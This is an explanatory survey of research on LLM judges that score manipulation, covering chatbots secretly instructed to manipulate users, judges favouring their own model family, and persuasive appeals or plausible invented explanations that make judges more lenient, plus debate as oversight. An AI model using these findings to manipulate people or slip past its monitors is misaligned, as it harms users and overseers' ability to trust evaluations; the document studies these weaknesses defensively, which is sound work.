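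The judges agreed fairly well. Dementaviciute and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat GPT-4o's judging on the three methods that used a judge, and kappa between the two was 0.63 to 0.69. On two of the methods, the two judges ranked the fifteen models almost identically. On the third, in which the judge rated how effective a conversation was from 1 to 5, the rankings correlated at 0.73. One method also had 211 human verdicts on which of two texts was more persuasive, and GPT-4o's kappa with them was 0.62. These results show that evaluations can disagree badly even when their judges are reasonably consistent. They don't show that the judges could recognise manipulation, because nobody asked them to.

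*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found even less agreement, and it did not use a judge model to score manipulation. The study tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In the sales setting, for example, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and a fixed rule compared the model's answers with the product's real specifications and defects. In the bargaining setting, a model counted as manipulative if it overstated what the goods were worth to it by more than 10%.

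Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of the first five settings and kept the sixth to test a separate prediction. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. They conclude that models don't have a stable tendency to manipulate.

That conclusion may be right, but the evidence is weaker than you'd expect from the number of scenarios. With only six models, two unrelated rankings will often correlate at 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, so the correlation between any one pair of scenarios is weak evidence. The scenarios also measure different things. In a game about contributing to a village fund, the score was the share of its tokens that a model kept for itself, which is selfish but needn't involve manipulation. In the debates, the score depended on whether jurors changed their minds, which is closer to efficacy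 than to propensity.

Developers can learn from both studies that a manipulation score applies only to the task it was measured on. Even a judge that marked every conversation correctly could rank a model first on sales conversations and last on political ones.

### When several judges make the same mistake

Agreement between judges is good evidence only if they usually make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of texts. The table compares the case where their mistakes are independent with the case where all three misjudge the same 15% of texts and their other mistakes are independent.

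| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two judges agree with each other | 68% | 91% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 84% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 98% | 83% |

The judges are equally accurate in both columns. Judges that share mistakes agree much more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, so a developer who saw only the agreement rates would choose the wrong panel.

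Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Some of the pairs that agreed most were related models. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of those. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel less diverse.

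Later results are consistent with this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the correct answer often lost the vote. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and that each gave those answers quite consistently when asked repeatedly. That comparison covered only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence on its own.

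The researchers could tell that the models were wrong because all of these questions had correct answers. On borderline cases of manipulation, they often couldn't tell. Shared errors are also harder to notice when the verdict is yes or no, because two judges that both miss a manipulative message necessarily give the same answer. Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong may choose different options, and that disagreement would warn someone of a problem.

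Some shared mistakes come from the judges' training, and choosing judges from different companies may reduce these. Others come from missing information. If no judge has the fund's history, ten judges will miss the 40% loss just as one would, and giving one judge that history would help more than adding nine judges without it.

### Judges that favour their own family

Models acting as judges can also share a tendency to favour their own responses, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. This bias may be related to how well models recognise their own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that were better at this also favoured their own text more strongly.

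A developer can stop a model from judging its own answers, but other models from the same family may be biased too. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts and chose the better answer in each pair, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge saw an answer it had written.

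A judge might prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall, so simply comparing how the Qwen judge treated Qwen and the other families made it look very biased. The same comparison made the Yi judge look fair because Yi's answers were the weakest. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. On this measure, all four families favoured their own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for which answers people preferred didn't reduce the effect, although the two people whose labels the researchers used agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

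Familiarity is a plausible cause. Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, word by word, as text from other families, and controlling for this difference removed 61% of the effect. Awuni and colleagues don't claim this proves that familiarity is the cause. They also found a bigger problem in the same data, which was that the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped.

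These were small models from 2024, and their task was to choose the better answer rather than detect manipulation. A judge might prefer familiar-sounding answers without rating them as less manipulative. Still, anyone using a judge from the persuader's own model family should check for leniency. The simplest way is to have judges from several families rate the same conversations and see whether each judge rates its own family's models as less manipulative than the other judges do.

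Of the five most capable models rated in *CogManip*, four had high manipulation scores, and the exception was GPT-5.4. The judge was GPT-4o, which is also from OpenAI. *CogManip* suggests that GPT-5.4's safety training may explain its low score. That could well be true, but a judge that was lenient towards GPT-5.4 would have produced the same result. Human labellers also rated some of GPT-5.4's conversations, so the researchers could usefully check whether people scored it lower than its rivals too.

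### Whether manipulative cues change people's minds

The other test of validity is whether a judge's verdict predicts anything, such as whether the listener changed their mind. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini allow this test because real people gave their opinions before and after the conversations that the judge rated. Akbulut and colleagues checked whether conversations containing a given cue were more likely to end with the participant holding the same view more strongly, switching sides, signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

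Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* change of belief, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make the participant distrust other people, the news or institutions were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what participants did.

Frightening people may work despite the negative correlation. Gemini may have used fear and guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would produce a negative correlation even if the appeals helped a little. Also, if many of the judge's flags were wrong, real associations between cues and outcomes would look weaker than they are, and a small one could go undetected.

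Random assignment of participants gives better evidence. In the policy conversations, the judge flagged more than three times as many replies when Gemini was instructed to use cues as when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two groups of participants didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Both groups changed their opinions more than people who had read cards, but the extra cues seem to have added little.

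Instructions to manipulate did have some effect on other topics. Participants more often came to hold their original view more strongly in the investment conversations, and more often switched to the other supplement in the health conversations. But the judge didn't rate those conversations, so we don't know whether manipulative cues were responsible.

### Real changes of mind and judges' scores

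*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested existing detection methods more directly. 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday matter, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim could be harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot, or good for the user. Other versions simply gave advice. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

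People's odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot was secretly pushing it. On average, ratings changed by 15.7 points in either direction, though many people's barely changed.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using the prompts from several earlier detection methods. Most of the scores did not correlate with how far people's ratings moved. The correlation was −0.02 for the prompt from Wang and colleagues' study of film dialogue and 0.04 for the one designed for courtroom dialogue. The only significant correlation, 0.14, came from a prompt that asked how persuasive the conversation was overall and didn't ask about manipulation.

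This test was demanding and, in one respect, unfair. The researchers correlated the scores with the size of the change, regardless of its direction. Someone who noticed the sales pitch and moved 30 points away from it counted the same as someone who moved 30 points toward it. Honest advice can also change people's minds, and a good detector of manipulation should give it a low score. So even a perfect detector's scores might not have correlated strongly with this outcome.

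The study also had a separate judge rate how manipulative conversations were. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.57. But the human raters agreed with each other only moderately, and they scored just 17 conversations. If the correlation is based on roughly that many conversations, its true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Two raters' scores can also correlate when one rater scores much lower than the other. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim, people gave conversations with hidden aims an average of 4.5, while the judge gave such conversations an average of 2.2. Both scored the ordinary advice between 1 and 1.5. The judge could tell the two kinds of conversation apart, but with a cut-off in the middle of the scale it would have missed many hidden aims that people considered obvious.

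The researchers also asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, a much stronger relationship than the detection scores had with the actual changes. Some of that correlation probably has nothing to do with the conversation. A person who starts at 95 can fall a long way but hardly rise, so predicting from the starting ratings alone that everyone would move towards the middle would probably also beat chance. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error of 20 points, compared with about 22 for assuming that everyone changed by the average amount.

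### A simulated user who gives way

In contrast to these weak results, *CogManip* reports a correlation of −0.89 between how manipulative a conversation was and how well the user resisted. Because of how the researchers produced this figure, it is much weaker evidence than it appears that a judge's manipulation score closely predicts the effect on the user.

GPT-4o, rather than real people, played all the users. Its instructions gave each user particular weaknesses and told it to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot targeted those weaknesses. The instructions therefore built in a link between manipulation and giving in. The chatbots' instructions also listed the user's weaknesses.

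GPT-4o was also the judge. In a single response, it scored the conversation for 15 manipulation strategies and then for the user's resistance, from 0 to 1. A judge that has just rated a conversation as highly manipulative is likely to treat the user's next concession as a sign of damage. The correlation may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's consistency in answering two related questions.

Averaging also made the figure larger. The researchers averaged each model's scores within each of five types of scenario, then correlated the resulting 65 averages rather than the scores of the 13,000 individual conversations. Each average covers 200 conversations, which smooths out most of the variation between individual users. Two measures can correlate strongly across such averages but only weakly across individual conversations.

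The judge's manipulation scores also match people's only loosely. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two annotators per conversation. They used the scale so differently that the researchers first had to convert every annotator's scores to a common scale. After that, the judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.459, so one set accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. *CogManip* calls this strong evidence of consistency. The correlation certainly isn't due to chance, but it may be too weak to justify relying on individual scores. The comparison also covered only manipulation scores, so it can't confirm the resistance scores that also went into the −0.89.

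Some details suggest that the judge mistook neutrality for manipulation. One of the 15 strategies it scored, "strategic sandbagging", means hiding an intention to steer the user behind a neutral manner. Higher scores for it went with *more* resistance. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for sandbagging and three other strategies rose. The judge could see the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its replies, and was told not to give a zero lightly. Together, these conditions could easily lead it to treat a balanced answer as disguised manipulation.

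The simulated users also gave way to different tactics than real people did. In *CogManip*, the strategy most closely linked to low resistance was emotional blackmail, which includes threatening the user with catastrophic consequences. Among DeepMind's human participants, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The two studies defined their categories differently and covered different subjects, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the DeepMind study is better evidence of how manipulation affects people, because it tested real people.

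### What changes a person's mind and what changes a model's

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models' reactions to arguments with people's. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. They then had eight models read each reply separately, take the role of the poster and answer whether the reply had changed their view.

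The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, which is little better than guessing, since half of the replies had succeeded. Their agreement with the posters' own reactions, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5.

People might not predict posters' reactions much better than models do. A poster's reaction depends on things no reader can see, including whether he was willing to admit that he had changed his mind. Some replies counted as failures also started discussions that later persuaded the poster. A fair test would have people guess the posters' reactions too.

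The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. This suggests another case of shared error but doesn't prove it either. Weather forecasters also agree with each other more than with the weather, because they use the same information and the weather is hard to predict.

Long replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models, which were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording helped with people but made no clear difference with the models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the posters but only 24% of the models on average, though there were only about 60 such replies. Appeals to expertise or personal experience worked somewhat better on the models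 than on people.

If a developer asked a judge with these tendencies how much harm a message was likely to do, it might underestimate an emotional appeal and overestimate a list of credentials. Its answer would also depend on how the question was worded. When Chen and colleagues told the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers rather than as the poster, every model became more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors almost reversed. As the poster, it wrongly reported a change of mind in 37.6% of cases and missed a real one in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly reported a change in 8.6% and missed a real one in 38.2%.

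### Manipulation that fails

Poor predictions of belief change are a serious problem for a judge that claims to measure efficacy, but much less of one for a judge that only claims to recognise a manipulative process. A fake deadline that the customer ignores is still process harm in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, and most people likewise think a swindler does wrong even when his victim sees through him. A judge that flagged the deadline would be right, even though the flag would not have helped predict what she did.

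This reply is weaker if an attempt must succeed to count as manipulation, as Susser and colleagues hold, though a judge could still look for what they call manipulative practices. It also helps less with the AI Act, whose test includes actual or likely harm.

If honest arguments also change minds, a judge of manipulation shouldn't predict belief change very well. A judge whose scores closely tracked how much people's beliefs changed would probably be measuring persuasiveness in general, and would penalise a doctor for giving a convincing explanation. This is another reason not to be reassured by a correlation of −0.89.

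The reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that any judge correctly recognises a manipulative process. To count as valid, a judge of process should still pass some test of prediction. It should give higher scores to a model instructed to use manipulative cues than to one without those instructions, as DeepMind's judge did. It should also flag a deadline more often when the terms of the offer show that the deadline is false.

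The judge's scores might also predict what people think of a conversation once they know the chatbot's aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* revealed that aim to participants at the end and asked whether it was morally wrong. A future study could instead ask whether the conversation had treated them unfairly, and compare their answers with the judge's scores. Some participants would resent any hidden aim, even if the advice was good and the arguments were honest. But participants would know the chatbot's aim and their own circumstances, which neither the judge nor an outside labeller can learn from the transcript.

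## Whether persuasion sways the judge

A company writes the fund message to persuade a customer, but it may also persuade the judge. If the judge is persuaded that switching is a good idea, it may be less likely to call the message manipulative. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler version of this problem. They ask a judge whether an answer is right, add something to the answer that might persuade the judge, and see whether the verdict changes.

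### Flawed maths with a persuasive sentence

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, used maths problems because complimenting the marker doesn't make a solution more correct. They took up to 100 problems from each of six collections, from school arithmetic to college level, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Fourteen judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence making one of seven kinds of appeal.

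The table covers four of the judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5). Each judge marked six collections, which makes 24 cases for each appeal. Hwang and colleagues' averages leave out the cases in which the score fell, so the last column averages all 24.

| Appeal to | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's past verdicts | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
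| An expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Fair return for the writer's effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| The judge's role as a logical model | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority opinion | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| The judge's vanity | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Even the strongest appeal added only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The choice of judge made a difference roughly ten times as large, with GPT-3.5 giving the flawed solutions about 4.1 on average and GPT-4o about 3.0.

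Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges were vulnerable, and each gave higher scores in some cases. But GPT-4o's score rose in only 14 of its 42 cases, and the appeals slightly lowered it on average. Appeals to majority opinion lowered it on all six collections. GPT-4o may have been penalizing attempts to influence it, although Hwang and colleagues didn't test this.

A small average effect could still matter when an appeal is chosen because it works on a particular judge, or when two answers are close. In one test, a Qwen judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems. Before any appeals, the first set of solutions won 36% of the comparisons, the second set won 41%, and the rest were ties. Adding an appeal to consistency to the first set raised its share to 42%, while the second set's share fell slightly to 40.5%. Nearly all of the first set's gain came from comparisons that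 had been ties.

The largest shift was in a tiny model, Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. An appeal to expert approval raised its average score on 40 competition problems from 3.07 to 4.69, an increase of 52.9%. The same appeal raised its scores on the other five collections by only 2.6% to 5.2%, so the larger increase isn't typical even for this model.

Size made surprisingly little difference among larger models. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to the largest, the appeal to consistency raised scores by an average of 3.7%, 8.5%, 7.9%, 2.4% and 4.0%.

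All these models are now several generations old. The study's design also makes it unclear how the appeals affected the judges. It included no correct solutions, so a judge that gave higher scores may have become more lenient toward all solutions, right or wrong. Hwang and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding a neutral sentence, which might have changed the scores too.

### More lenient or less able to tell

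Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates how readily a judge accepts answers from how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the judge finds each answer convincing to some degree and accepts any answer above a cut-off. Right answers look more convincing on average, but right and wrong answers overlap. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how far apart the two groups are, and the criterion, $c$, measures where the cut-off lies.

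$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\frac{z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})}{2}$$

Hits are the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and false alarms are the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a $d'$ of 0, and a negative $c$ means it leans towards accepting.

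Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and its criterion is 0. Now suppose the answers come with persuasive explanations, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity falls only slightly, to 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49, but its criterion moves to −0.40, which means it has become more lenient. This leniency is the main reason it now accepts twice as many wrong answers.

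*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test 14 newer models that can read images as judges. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often confuse models, and got 96 wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation of about 80 to 100 words. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answer, and others were rewritten using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

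| | No explanation | Plain justification | Original reasoning | Persuasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Right answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

On average, the criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in sensitivity. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect. When a plausible explanation was added to wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without one, the judge accepted 36% to 39% of them.

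These judges were bad at the task to begin with, so their sensitivity couldn't fall much. But Cai and colleagues also gave 12 of them 120 easier questions about objects in photographs. Based on the average acceptance rates, their sensitivity on these questions started at about 1.7 and didn't fall, but they still accepted more wrong answers.

The study also had the controls that the maths experiment lacked. Generic text that only sounded like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. So an explanation had to support the particular answer to win the judges over.

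The judges also made mistakes when they knew the answer. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93% correctly themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. That fell to 77% when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations.

Some newer models resisted persuasion better. When judges saw explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight openly available models and by about 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. It rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On the photographs, however, a plain justification lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges with the least reasoning each company allowed, so judges that reason for longer may do better.

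The designer can correct a criterion shift by setting a stricter cut-off if every answer comes with an explanation, but not if only some do. In the worked example, suppose the judge accepts 90% of the right answers, which come without explanations, and 20% of the wrong answers, which come with them. Sensitivity across the whole batch is then 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, down from 2.56, and no single cut-off will restore it. This may be the more realistic case, because a dishonest persuader has more reason than an honest one to add whatever makes a judge lenient.

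### Plain reasons and obvious rhetoric

On average, the persuasive rewrites misled the judges no more than the plain justifications did. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, from 1 to 5. The raters agreed closely on which techniques were the most rhetorical, but across the 41 techniques their ratings did not correlate with how much the judges were misled. Threats had the highest rating and dense information the lowest, yet they reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by almost the same amount, 15.2 and 14.4 points.

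This suggests that screening out heated language would not be enough to protect a judge. The plain justifications averaged only 1.5 on the rhetoric scale. They resemble the fund message's "returned 25% last year" more than a guilt trip, because they give a specific reason that sounds relevant and leave the reader to check it. The judges could have checked the explanations against the image, but they often accepted the wrong answer.

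### Warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues tried telling a judge to ignore attempts to persuade it, using one Qwen judge and one collection of problems. The instruction reduced the effect of some appeals, including appeals to consistency, but did little against appeals to the judge's role or to a fair return for effort. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse, because the persuasive claim often appeared in the judge's reasoning.

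Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence instructions on ten judges. The judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations and 24.4% with persuasive explanations. Warning them that the explanation might be persuasive raised the rate only to 25.2%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. The most effective instruction, to be conservative about accepting answers, raised it to 30.4%.

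Even where an instruction worked, it may only have made the judge stricter. Gemma 3-12B, one of the openly available judges, responded most strongly to the instruction to be conservative. It rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but also 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.64. With the warning about persuasion, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected more wrong answers (25.3%, up from 15.7%) but also nearly three times as many right ones.

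A stricter judge may still be worth having if wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Before adopting a warning, a developer should measure both kinds of error and test the warning on the model that will do the judging, since the same warning made some judges slightly less likely to reject wrong answers. None of these instructions gave the judge any new information, such as a reference answer.

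### Verdicts that change when someone objects

A judge can also give the same verdict every time it reads a text and then abandon it when somebody disagrees. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when the researchers argued for the answer that the judge had rejected, it changed its verdict 49% of the time. Each challenge expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed, or offered reasons. Citing experts was the most effective and reversed 74% of verdicts.

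Some of these reversals corrected a mistake. Where human preferences were available, the judges were only slightly more likely to reverse a verdict that people disagreed with (54%) than one that people agreed with (45%). Because most of the original verdicts matched people's, 64% of the reversals replaced a verdict that people agreed with. Under the appeal to experts, the judges' agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%. The judges' stated confidence was always at least 70 out of 100, so it gave no useful warning.

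These challenges always opposed the judge's verdict, so they couldn't show whether the judge was adopting the challenger's answer or just abandoning its own when challenged. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported it. The judges changed only 19.4% of their verdicts. They ended up with the challenger's answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request to reconsider, so the challenges didn't steer them toward that answer overall.

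Those figures imply that the judges dropped a verdict roughly one time in five, whether or not the challenger agreed with it. That is strange, and hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first test. Objections clearly led these two judges to drop some verdicts, but how often seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

In both tests, an appeal to experts swayed the judges most easily. In the first, the judges also reversed 75% of their verdicts on pairs where they had initially disagreed with each other, compared with 43% on the rest. If judges of manipulation behave similarly, objections will reduce their reliability most in borderline cases, where human labels are also least reliable.

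Most judges give one verdict and nobody argues with it. A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping it that way and sending any appeal to a fresh copy of the judge that hasn't seen the first verdict.

### Arguments that should change a judge's mind

A judge that no argument could move would be easy to build but useless, because a judge that can't recognise a good reason can't tell a fair warning from a scare. In the maths experiment, the right response to a plea for pity was to ignore it, but an expert's approval would be some evidence if the expert existed. A sound explanation is also a legitimate reason to trust an answer.

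Hearing both sides of a legal case is pointless if the judge can't be persuaded, but the judge should decide the case on its merits rather than side with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) examined this difficulty in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models wrote 1,200 short arguments for the two sides, and 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, decided cases after reading one argument from each side.

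The four advocates appeared on either side at random, so each would win about half of its cases if the quality of the arguments made no difference. Depending on the judge, the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, and 63% to 91% of the time in the most one-sided pairing.

That range doesn't show which judges were good. A judge might resist a skilled advocate because it has reached its own view of the case, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle and Lillis therefore swapped the order of the two sides in cases that paired the strongest advocate with the weakest. They also had each judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result, either as a fresh case or as a user's reply to its first decision.

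| Judge | Better advocate's average win rate | Winner changed when the order changed | Switched, fresh case | Switched, reply to its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |

The first three judges look equally independent in the first column, but GPT-5 nano was close to guessing. Its choice of winner depended on the order more than half the time, and it usually gave in to whichever argument it was shown. The other two mostly kept their own judgment on a new case. A developer who chose a judge only for its resistance to persuasion could easily end up with the worst of the three.

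Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its decision when a user objected to it as when the same kind of argument appeared in a fresh case. All four Claude set-ups showed this pattern, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to training that makes models agree with users too readily. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. So some models besides the GPT-4o models that Dutta and Moharir tested give way to objections, but not all do.

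There is some reassuring evidence that the winning advocates won because of better legal points. In a separate test, two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, and only one had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but usually only slightly.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.116. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did. The judge models found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. When experts agree so little, nobody can say how much of a judge's persuadability is a proper response to good arguments and how much is weakness.

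A judge of manipulation is in a similar position. To assess the fund message, it has to consider whether a 25% return is really a reason to switch, which means taking the argument seriously.

### From wrong scores to missed manipulation

In these four studies, judges decided whether an answer was correct, which answer was better or who should win a case. None of the judges had to decide whether a text was manipulative, so the studies don't show that a persuasive text can avoid being called manipulative. Published tests of that seem to be rare. The detection studies by Wilczyński and colleagues and by Google DeepMind used texts written to influence a quiz player or a participant, but the texts weren't designed to avoid detection by the judge.

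These results might not carry over to judging manipulation, because the judge could treat the appeals themselves as evidence. An appeal to majority opinion is close to social conformity pressure, one of the eight cues on DeepMind's list. A sentence that raises a maths marker's score for a flawed solution by a tenth of a point might lead a judge of manipulation to flag the same text. GPT-4o's scores dropped after such appeals, which fits this possibility.

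A plausible explanation is more worrying because it may contain no cue to find. If the company behind the savings message adds a sensible-sounding but invented reason for the Friday deadline, a judge that looks for cues might see less pressure in the message. By analogy with the image judges, the judge might not catch the invented reason even if it had the means to check.

The rhetoric ratings are the closest to direct evidence. One of the three raters, Qwen3-VL-32B, was also a judge. It largely agreed with the other raters about which techniques were rhetorical, but when judging, it rejected 43.8% of wrong answers that came without explanations and only 21.3% of those with persuasive explanations. Recognising rhetoric evidently didn't protect it. But rating and judging were separate tasks, and the raters saw neither the image nor the correct answer, so they couldn't identify a misleading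 explanation that was calmly written.

A direct test would use manipulative and honest messages whose background facts the researchers know. The judge would see each message with and without a plausible justification and say whether it was manipulative. The honest messages would show whether a justification made the judge worse at telling the two kinds apart or only less willing to flag anything. The researchers could then repeat the test with the background documents attached, to see whether the facts protect the judge better than a warning does. They should also let the persuader make several attempts, because a single fixed appeal puts less pressure on the judge than two debaters competing for its verdict or a model being trained against it.

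## Judges in debate and in training experiments

A judge that reads only the fund message has to recognise unaided that "returned 25% last year" may hide an earlier loss. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue for opposite answers, each trying to persuade the judge. If one says that the fund is a good buy, the other gains by bringing up the 40% loss. The opponent's objections help the judge detect a misleading argument, but the judge still has to recognise which objections are good.

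The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie" (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*). This is plausible when the evidence is at hand, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and an opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. It is less plausible when the company's model replies in one sentence that the loss happened under a previous manager, because refuting that claim requires a set of company records. Researchers also worry about obfuscated arguments, which sound persuasive but are too convoluted for the judge to evaluate.

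*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reviews some of the mathematics behind debate. Someone can prove that a logic puzzle has a solution by showing the solution, which is easy to check. Many true claims have no such short proof. But two debaters can keep narrowing their dispute until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, a judge with modest abilities can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

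The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistake about the last small claim. For manipulation, careful judges may disagree about that claim, such as how guilty the daughter in Barnhill's New York story ought to feel. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that oversight methods in general assume one person can judge each piece of a task clearly and correctly, but that experts are likely to disagree about some of the pieces.

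### Early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In most studies the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50%. This makes consultancy easy to beat, and a better test is whether judges also do better with debate than when they answer alone.

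The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The questions were about a long text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges got up to 88% of the answers right, according to a summary in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In this line of experiments, the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen rather than from better reasoning about the arguments.

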